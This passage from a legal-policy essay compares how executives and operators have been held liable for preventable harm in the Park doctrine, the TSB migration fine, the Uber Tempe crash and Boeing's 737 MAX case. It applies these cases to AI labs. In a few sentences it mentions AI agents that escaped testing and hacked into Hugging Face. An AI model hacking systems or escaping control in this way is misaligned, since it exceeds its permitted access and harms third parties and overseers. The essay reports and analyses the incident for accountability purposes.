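AI law mostly lacks such an offence. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), written after the Hugging Face break-in, concludes that no criminal offence squarely fits what the agents did, and cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* in support of a new offence for companies. Whoever approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July may well have had the responsibility and authority that *Park* requires, but prosecutors could not charge that person without an underlying violation.

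Food law also had inspectors, whose letters showed that Park had been notified of the problem. The violation, rodents in a food warehouse, was fairly easy to recognise, whereas an offence of "inadequate testing" would be much vaguer. An executive cannot fairly be blamed for failing to prevent a violation that even specialists could not have identified beforehand, so legislators would have to specify which tests a lab must run or which safeguards it must have.

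### Recent use and the change in US policy

Prosecutors have used the doctrine more in some periods than in others. *Misdemeanor Charges Drive FDA's Park Doctrine Enforcement* (The Tan Sheet, 2010) reported that the FDA planned to push for more misdemeanour cases against executives, and the Federalist Society described "increased vigor" two years later. Even so, *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years* (Fleder and Thomas, 2016) counted *DeCoster* among the first cases in decades to examine the doctrine's limits. Liskow called the doctrine's use "relatively rare". Reliable counts of recent cases are hard to find.

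None of the convictions of individuals described in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), which covers cases that attracted attention in 2025, rested on position alone. Three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, for example, pleaded guilty over an alleged scheme to hide a fault in lead-testing devices that gave falsely low results. The former chief executive and chief operating officer admitted offences involving intent to defraud and mislead, and the former quality director admitted making false statements to the FDA. The court sentenced all three to home detention, the longest for a year, whereas the DeCosters went to prison after being convicted under a far lower fault standard.

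On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025), an order that discourages prosecutions of this kind. It calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Under the order, prosecutors should concentrate on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order doesn't fit the Park doctrine exactly, because it targets federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, whereas officers like Park broke an Act of Congress. Even so, Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* suggested that the FDA might reconsider which cases it refers to the Justice Department.

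The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), has since moved in that direction. In June 2025 it published a policy on criminal referrals (Reed Smith, *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations*). In a report the following May, HHS (2026) listed seven strict liability offences among the FDA's criminal regulations. It affirmed that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct, and promised to consider alternatives to strict liability where appropriate.

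The Justice Department has also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, the specialist office that oversaw food and drug prosecutions, and moved the work to other units. Ropes & Gray expect that misdemeanour cases "may become less palatable" under the order and that the reorganisation may make enforcement less consistent. In March 2026 the department announced a separate policy on charges against companies, which Hull and Walsh (2026) discuss in *What Does DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy Mean*.

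These changes affect whom prosecutors choose to charge, but the Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it have not changed. The order creates no rights that defendants can enforce in court. A later president can also withdraw it, as happened to a similar order from Trump's first term (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement*). Since federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, an executive who neglects a violation under the present policy could still face prosecution under the next administration.

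## TSB's information chief and the test of reasonable steps

Like the Park doctrine, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime starts from a person's post, but it also requires a regulator to show that the person did too little. It has covered banks since March 2016 and applies only to financial firms. Its usual sanctions are fines, public censures and bans from working in finance. In 2023 a regulator used it against Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of the bank TSB, who had accepted a supplier's assurance that a new computer system was ready. Someone at an AI lab who approves a release based on other people's tests is in much the same position.

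### Approved posts and written responsibilities

The regime grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), a parliamentary commission had found that the old rules left senior people's responsibilities unclear and worked mainly as a check on appointment. Under the new rules, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to certain senior posts, and each application must include a written statement of the person's responsibilities. The regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. For less senior jobs in which someone could still do significant harm, the bank itself must certify every year that the people in them are fit to do the work.

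A regulator can penalise a senior manager who was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach of the rules. It can also enforce a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. Under a similar statutory "duty of responsibility", a manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a rule in an area they ran and they failed to take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Ignorance of the breach is not in itself a defence under the conduct rule or the statutory duty.

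### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament passed a harsher version in 2013. Once a firm had broken a rule, the law would have presumed the responsible senior manager guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps (Mondaq, *Relief For Senior Managers*). The parliamentary commission had strongly recommended reversing the burden of proof in this way, and the government and both regulators had supported it (Venkata, 2016, *A change of heart*).

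The Treasury dropped the requirement that managers prove their innocence in October 2015, five months before the regime began. It was planning to extend the regime from banks to the whole financial industry, including tens of thousands of much smaller firms, and thought the requirement would be disproportionate for their managers. Some credit unions rely on volunteers for senior posts. The Treasury also wanted one rule for everyone. The managers' duty would stay the same, but regulators would have to prove that a manager had breached it.

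The point about small firms is reasonable but does not explain why the largest banks should benefit too. The regulators already tailored other parts of the regime to a firm's size, so the Treasury could have kept the reversed burden for big banks if it had cared less about consistency. Bankers had a different objection to the original plan. In City A.M.'s *Treasury’s U-turn plugs brain drain fears*, a head-hunter said it would have put people off taking senior jobs. Opposition MPs resisted the change in the House of Commons and lost.

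Skadden's *The UK Softens Its Approach to Senior Banker Regulatory Liability* (2015) described the outcome as a return to normal, in which the regulator has to prove which reasonable steps the manager failed to take. This matters most when records are poor. Under the reversed burden, a manager with no minutes or emails showing what they had done would probably have lost. Under the present rule, missing records weaken the regulator's case, although the regulator only has to show that a breach is more likely than not.

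### A new computer system in one weekend

TSB had about 5.2 million customers when it changed its computer systems. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' systems, which it had the right to use until 2024. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, made a takeover bid for TSB in March 2015, partly to save money by moving TSB onto Sabadell's own banking software. TSB then hired Sabadell's computing subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build, test and run a British version of that software.

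TSB moved most of its services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. Customers' data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch equipment. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve the last of them until December. Returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible by then. The PRA and FCA together fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England's announcement of Abarca's penalty four months later.

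TSB's own documents resolved most of the dispute over Abarca's duty. He held an approved post as the most senior executive responsible for information technology, and his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS and for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules in that relationship. TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability".

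Until he joined TSB in October 2015, Abarca was both chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm and Sabadell's information chief. The PRA found that TSB had relied too heavily on SABIS because the two companies belonged to the same group, but it did not accuse Abarca of a conflict of interest.

### What Abarca accepted and what he should have asked

SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work. SABIS considered four of them critical, and on 4 April 2018 it asked those four to confirm that they were ready. Three had replied by the next day, when SABIS wrote to Abarca reporting their replies and the test results so far. A few tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds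 system. All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. The other executives signed the same attestation, but his had an extra paragraph about the supplier, SABIS. The paragraph repeated SABIS's expectation that it would have met its obligations in time, and ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the board considered a 972-page memorandum recommending that TSB go ahead. The letter from SABIS was in an online data room, but nobody had put it in the board's papers.

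| What Abarca relied on | Its weakness | What the PRA expected of him |
|---|---|---|
| SABIS's letter of 5 April | It was partly a forecast, and the remaining tests finished only on 17 April | Get further formal assurance before the board's decision on 18 April |
| The critical suppliers' confirmations | Most came with caveats about unfinished work | Check whether SABIS had examined them critically, and have it obtain firmer ones |
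| SABIS's ability to do the job | Services that had moved early had run into trouble | Formally reassess SABIS in the light of those problems |
| Suppliers' contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules | A contract does not show what a supplier has actually done | Find out how SABIS tested, monitored and controlled its suppliers |

Abarca had good reason to be suspicious. TSB had moved some services early, including the mobile app and cash machines, and every move had caused problems. In October 2017 he and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects behind these problems. The same month, the chief risk officer warned the board in a report that TSB still could not understand the risks it ran through SABIS and its suppliers.

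The optometrist in *R v Rose* skipped an examination, and she won her appeal because the court judged the risk by what she knew without it. Abarca could not use that argument, because his breach was the failure to find out.

### The fine and what the PRA did not allege

The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income from TSB in the tax year before the migration, about £777,000. It took 15 per cent of this, £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, been dishonest or lacked integrity.

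A case based on what Abarca knew would have been much weaker. He knew some tests and tasks were unfinished when the suppliers gave their confirmations, but nothing in the PRA's findings suggests he knew the system would fail. The PRA accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the bank was ready.

Causation was also less of an obstacle than it would have been in a claim for damages. The rule is about the steps a manager takes, so the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) could prove the breach without proving that better steps would have prevented the disruption. It traced the technical failures mainly to faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and concluded that Abarca's failings had "contributed significantly" to the disruption. It did not show that tougher questions would have uncovered those faults, and SABIS might have answered such questions with a more confident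 letter. The PRA treated the harm as a reason for a larger fine.

The PRA's test was whether his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. This allows competent managers to disagree, but the published decision contains no evidence of what information chiefs at other banks would have done with such a letter. At the *Herald* trial, prosecutors did call witnesses from other shipping lines, and their evidence damaged the prosecution's case. Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

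### Who set the timetable

Sabadell drew up the first timeline, which aimed for migration by the end of 2017. The PRA does not name anyone responsible for it. Abarca began designing the migration in July 2015, while still at Sabadell. In March 2016, he and another TSB executive presented the board with a plan to migrate on 5 November 2017.

When testing fell behind, Abarca was "instrumental" in the decision to postpone. TSB announced on 29 September 2017 that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, but it did not finish the new plan and get the board's approval until 24 October. The plan included 15 principles to reduce the risk, mostly about testing. By January 2018 the work was late again. TSB's risk staff warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the principles, but TSB migrated that month.

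Departing from the testing principles to keep to the schedule looks more like a safety shortcut than anything else in the case, but the PRA penalised Abarca for a different failing. He had helped to set the timetable and later to delay it. The penalty did not apply to whoever at Sabadell wanted the migration finished by the end of 2017, or to the directors who approved the second plan. Abarca's written responsibilities included managing the migration, so the PRA could perhaps have pursued him over the schedule as well. It may have found a case based on the supplier's letter easier to prove, because the letter was addressed to him and he had vouched for it in writing.

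In the invented lab, the person most like Abarca is the safety head, who signed a summary without asking which tests had run. A regulator with these powers would probably start with her or him. To hold the chief executive responsible too, it would have to argue that anyone who sets a launch date should check that it leaves enough time for the tests. That argument is plausible, but the TSB decision did not address it.

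### How often regulators have used the regime

According to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, the first senior manager penalised was Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, whom the two regulators fined £642,430 in 2018. His case was about his own attempt to identify a whistleblower, so it revealed little about the duty to supervise. Abarca's case was the first about reasonable steps. The PRA later fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* counted this as only the third completed action against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules.

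Far more investigations end with no penalty. The FCA opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024. Of the 30 closed cases for which it gave an outcome, two led to a fine or public censure, none to a ban and 28 to no formal action. Those two are hard to reconcile with JD Supra's count, since the PRA brought the Abarca and Wyelands cases. Most likely, the FCA included senior managers it had penalised under other rules. In late 2024 Ashurst, a law firm, found that the FCA had never penalised anyone under the conduct rules on managerial oversight. Neither regulator had ever used the statutory duty of responsibility, which replaced the reversed burden of proof.

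The low numbers do not prove that the standard is too hard to meet. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a House of Lords committee that enforcement staff had investigated almost every case that reached them, according to HSF Kramer (2024), so many of the 28 may have been weak from the start. Managers may also have become more careful for fear of investigation, which would not appear in enforcement figures. But the regime covers some 48,000 firms besides banks and insurers, according to the FCA, and two decisions on reasonable steps give their managers little guidance.

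The FCA has since become more active. According to Ashurst, it opened cases against 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers, three of them chief executives. The FCA's *Enforcement data* for 2025/26 records fines on 18 individuals and 218 people under investigation at the end of March 2026, but it does not count senior managers separately.

### Reasonable steps for a manager who relies on AI

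Abarca relied on people who could at least have told him which tests were unfinished. Banks now also rely on AI models, and in 2026 British politicians and regulators disagreed about how much more guidance managers needed on what reasonable steps mean when they use them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI, and who is accountable if it causes harm. The FCA had argued that its existing rules were flexible enough, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*.

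In July the FCA published a review that its board had commissioned from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the review found the regulatory framework sound but "under strain" because AI systems are acting with more autonomy and the human role is changing. It recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies to such systems. Firms that responded to the review had asked for no new AI-specific rules, but CMS's *The Mills Review* noted that the meaning of "reasonable steps" was still unsettled.

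The FCA welcomed the review and defended its reliance on general principles, including the Senior Managers Regime. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay as it was, with some clarification and a guide to good and poor practice later in 2026. The committee and the FCA therefore agree that managers are accountable but disagree about how much a regulator should specify in advance.

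In the TSB decision, the PRA held that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities and that suitable contracts were not enough. Suppose a bank uses an outside company's AI model to decide who gets a loan. On that reasoning, the responsible manager should do more than choose a reputable supplier and watch for complaints. The manager should also ask which tests the supplier has completed and which results are only expected, and ask again after anything goes wrong.

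The comparison works less well where nobody knows the answer. SABIS's remaining tests finished the day before the board's decision, so Abarca could have asked for the results. But an AI company may be unable to predict how its model will treat unusual applicants, however often the bank asks. The reasonable step may then be to limit what the model can decide without a person's approval. A bank may also struggle to identify which senior manager is responsible for its AI, because so many people may be involved, warned Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

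The government is loosening other parts of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes plans to take the annual certification of less senior staff out of the statute and to let regulators reduce the number of posts that need advance approval, while keeping a strong framework of individual accountability. A bill to remove the more prescriptive requirements was before the House of Lords in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

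None of these rules binds AI labs. The Senior Managers Regime covers firms authorised to provide financial services, so a bank manager who uses a lab's model must take reasonable steps, but the people who tested the model at the lab have no such duty. Britain has a separate regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector, which could bring AI and cloud companies under the regulators' powers. The government had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*. If a lab gave a bank a careless assurance about its model, the regulators could fine the bank manager who accepted it but would have no power under the Senior Managers Regime over the person at the lab who gave it.

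## The Uber test driver and the Boeing pilot

Carlos Abarca was a senior executive with written responsibility for the system that failed. In two American cases, prosecutors charged only one person, who was far less senior. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car when it killed a pedestrian in 2018. Mark Forkner was a Boeing pilot who dealt with the regulator over training for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, a jury acquitted Forkner, and no court convicted either company.

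### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its driving software on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, using modified Volvos with an employee in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

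The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers routinely encountered them.

The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, and sounded no alarm until that second was over. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer away far too late.

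### What Uber had decided

Uber had made several decisions that left the car dependent on Vasquez.

| Uber's decision | Why | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay emergency braking by one second, and never brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash | False alarms might have caused violent, needless braking | For that second, only the driver could prevent the crash |
| Switch off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's software was driving | The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands | In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest |
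| Cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars | The remaining driver had more to do and no colleague to notice a hazard or a phone |
| Seldom check the video of drivers | Managers usually looked only after someone reported a possible breach | Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash |

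Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one comes closest to a safety shortcut, because one purpose was to get more cars on the road with the same staff. Uber could reply that the second person's job had been to record events on a laptop, not to watch the road. But when it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and made watching the road part of the job.

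Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking system for a technical reason. But within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, so the problem was evidently solvable. Volvo's simulations assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, which biases the result in favour of its system. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

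The weak monitoring may be the hardest decision to defend, because Uber knew that drivers broke its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on video, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Anyone who saw those figures had reason to know that the ban alone was not enough. The cameras were already in the cars, so more checks would mainly have taken supervisors' time.

The NTSB attributes all four decisions to the company and does not identify the managers who made them. It reports that Uber's testing group had no dedicated safety manager and that the head of operations also had those duties. A prosecutor looking for an individual would probably have started with the head of operations and the records of the decision to cut the crew.

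### Why only the driver faced charges

The Maricopa County Attorney's office would normally have handled the case, but he passed it to Yavapai County because his office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether she considered individual managers, or what she thought of the decision to cut the crew. The NTSB did not adopt its findings on Uber's management until eight months later.

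With Uber cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back there for possible charges. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber not criminally liable*, she also called for expert analysis of what the driver should have seen that night. The case had therefore narrowed to the driver before anyone charged Vasquez.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

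Under Arizona law, the original charge of negligent homicide required prosecutors to prove that Vasquez's criminal negligence caused Herzberg's death. The endangerment charge that replaced it required recklessness, a higher fault standard, but prosecutors needed to show only that she had exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore accepted that she had taken a serious risk with another person's safety, but no court decided how far she, rather than Uber's design and staffing, had caused the death.

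### How far Vasquez was to blame

The evidence against Vasquez was strong. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, and its rules banned phones and required her to watch the road with her hands close to the wheel. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it.

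Vasquez could also have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision only as contributing factors.

The argument that Vasquez was a fall guy starts with her job. People who monitor a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency, and they get worse at catching the machine's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk nor taken effective precautions. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said in a separate statement that the crash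 was "predictable and avoidable".

Complacency is a better excuse for letting attention drift than for choosing to watch a television programme. Vasquez started streaming at 9.16 p.m., shortly before the car reached a public road, so she was not just slowly losing concentration during a dull drive. Months of uneventful trips may have convinced her that watching was safe, but she still chose to break a rule she knew.

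The Uber test driver was at fault, and it was fair to hold her responsible for that choice. She was also a fall guy to the extent that the original homicide charge treated the death as her responsibility alone. Uber had decided to rely mainly on one unsupervised person to prevent a fatal mistake by the software, and nobody faced a charge for that decision.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, and the nearest human operator takes the blame.

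Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But they had no direct reading of the cooling water in one crucial tank, and they were misled when they inferred it from another. It later emerged that managers had directed workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners to save time and money.

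Elish applied the idea to the Uber crash when charges against Vasquez were still only a possibility. Within days of Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but had not ruled out charges against the driver. Elish considers a moral crumple zone "more than just" a scapegoat, because nobody has to plan it. A company can create one simply by designing a system in which a person must step in at the last moment, since that person will be the most visible when something goes wrong.

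Elish's concept fits Vasquez less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread a confusing control room. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her argument does not show that the charge against Vasquez was wrong. It is more useful as a criticism of Uber, which relied on a task people are known to perform badly as its main safeguard.

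An AI lab can put someone in a similar position. The on-call responders who let OpenAI's test run in June 2026 were closer to the agents than any executive was. If agents escape again, the log will make it much easier to identify the responder who did not pause the activity than the manager who decided how many responders to employ.

### What Forkner allegedly hid from the regulator

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to need little extra training, which would save its customers money. A unit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, decided how much training the pilots needed. As Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Forkner was responsible for giving that unit accurate and complete information about how the new model differed from the old one.

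One difference was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Boeing originally intended it to operate only outside normal flight, and Forkner asked the FAA to leave it out of the training material. In March 2016 Boeing expanded the conditions in which it could operate.

Prosecutors alleged that Forkner discovered the change around November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the FAA to save Boeing money. According to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the FAA unit then deleted every reference to MCAS from its final report, published in July 2017. U.S. airlines based their manuals and training on that report, so their pilots learned nothing about the system. The unit found out about the change only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia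 on 29 October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March. MCAS had been operating shortly before each crash, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

If the allegation was true, Forkner took a safety shortcut by weakening a safety review to save money. The October 2021 indictment charged him with defrauding Boeing's American customers, not with killing anyone. Those customers had paid tens of millions of dollars for aircraft without being given important information about them. The airlines that lost aircraft and passengers were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Because the charge was fraud, prosecutors did not have to prove that Forkner's silence had caused the crashes, but they did have to prove that he intended to deceive.

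Prosecutors initially charged the Boeing pilot with six counts. Two were for fraud involving aircraft parts, and the judge dismissed both in February 2022 because MCAS did not fit the statute's definition of a "part", which listed things such as frames, engines and propellers. The other four were for wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### What the engineers had told him

Forkner's defence was that he never learned that MCAS had become more powerful. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reported the defence's claim that Boeing's engineers had not told him. In *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial*, slides for a legal conference, his lawyers at Gerger Hennessy Martin (2022) summarised their further arguments that the change was immaterial and that the FAA already knew about it.

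According to the lawyers' slides, the government's evidence of what Forkner knew was a chat from November 2016. After a session in a flight simulator, he messaged a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors treated this as the moment he learned the truth. His lawyer said in 2019 that the simulator was not working properly, which would mean that Forkner was describing a fault in the simulator, not the aircraft's new design.

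The word "unknowingly" helps to defend what he had told the FAA before that day, but it helps less with his silence afterwards. If he had just realised that his earlier statements were false, he had several months to correct them before the FAA published its report. The prosecution therefore depended on whether a few informal messages proved that he understood what the engineers had done.

On 23 March 2022, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted the Boeing pilot of all four counts (Koenig, Associated Press, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). One juror suggested that the problem was more of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*. The verdict itself establishes only that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond reasonable doubt.

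According to the defence, knowledge at Boeing was divided much as it is in the invented lab. The engineers knew that MCAS had changed, and Forkner knew what the FAA believed about it, but nobody put the two together. The case against him would have been stronger if prosecutors had only needed to show that he failed to take reasonable steps, because someone whose job was to tell the regulator how the aircraft had changed could be expected to ask the engineers.

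### What the settlement said about senior management

Boeing settled before prosecutors charged Forkner. In January 2021 it signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain conditions during that time. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted misconduct without pleading guilty and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the families of those who died.

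The agreement blamed two of Boeing's technical pilots for deceiving the FAA. It said the misconduct was not pervasive, few employees had taken part and senior management had not facilitated it. The Justice Department gave this as a reason for not imposing an independent monitor, an outsider who checks that a company keeps its promises. PubKGroup, a legal news service, likewise wrote that the department considered specific individuals responsible.

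This statement was negotiated, and no witness had to defend it under cross-examination. Boeing had an interest in blaming two pilots, and prosecutors needed to justify going without a monitor. Even if managers did not facilitate a lie to the FAA, the statement leaves open whether they pressed staff to keep training to a minimum, or should have checked that the regulator knew about the change. If prosecutors had later charged a senior executive, the defence would have quoted the statement against them.

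Another passage in the agreement supported Forkner. It recorded that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, who decided whether the aircraft was fit to fly and not how much training pilots needed, about the expanded role of MCAS. This makes a plan to hide the change from the FAA harder to believe, though it does not show that Forkner was honest with the training unit. It also suggests that the regulator had a many-hands problem of its own.

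In its settlement, Boeing admitted to a crime committed through two of its pilots. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. The acquittal does not legally contradict the settlement, because the charges were different and Boeing's admission was never tested at trial. But no court has found any individual responsible for the deception.

### How Boeing's own case ended

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Prosecutors then offered the company a choice between a guilty plea and a trial, and in July it agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, according to Fortune (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the plea deal, and it collapsed.

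The department replaced the plea agreement in May 2025 with a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could choose its own compliance consultant and again avoided an independent monitor. The department argued that a jury might have spared Boeing any further punishment. That risk may have been fairly small, since Boeing had already admitted the underlying conduct and agreed to plead guilty, but Forkner's quick acquittal is unlikely to have encouraged prosecutors.

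O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, though he also said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as quoted in Insurance Journal (2026). The victims' families asked an appeals court to intervene. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the department had not violated their rights under the federal law on crime victims, and in May it declined to rehear the case.

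### Closest to the harm and closest to the evidence

Prosecutors charged Vasquez and Forkner for different reasons. Vasquez was closest to the harm. She was alone in the car and could have braked until almost the last moment, so the link between her conduct and Herzberg's death was short and easy to explain to a jury. The link to whoever had cut the crew to one person five months earlier was less direct, because a second person might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away, but might also have been looking at a screen.

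Forkner had not designed MCAS, and the first crash came almost two years after his chat, but the written evidence implicated him most directly. Fraud cases depend on what someone said and what they knew when they said it. Forkner's job was to make statements to the regulator, and he had apparently described his own state of mind in a message. An executive who asked for minimal training at a meeting might have influenced the outcome more but left a prosecutor much less to quote.

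The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the difference in outcome. Recordings showed what Vasquez did, and streaming records showed why. But jurors had to decide what Forkner meant by his messages, and a message clear enough to justify a charge may still leave reasonable doubt about what the writer knew.

The engineer, whose log entry proves knowledge of the warning, is the person in the invented lab most like Forkner. If the lab's staff expect prosecutors to follow the written evidence, they have a reason to stop writing things down. That would make it harder to prove what anyone knew, including the executives who set the deadline.

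## What AI laws and bills require to be proved against individuals

Prosecutors charged the Uber driver with negligent homicide and the Boeing pilot with fraud, under laws that were not written with driving software or MCAS in mind. California and New York now have laws aimed at AI developers, and politicians elsewhere have proposed more. Most of these laws and bills penalise only the company. The few that could be used against individuals differ a good deal in what a prosecutor would have to prove.

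### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill deals only with hacking by AI agents. It has one test for operators, who run an agent, and another for developers, who build it.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. The Act's existing recklessness offence requires prosecutors to prove intentional unauthorised access. Under the bill, they would apparently need to prove only that the operator knowingly ran the agent, which is far easier because people rarely run agents by accident.

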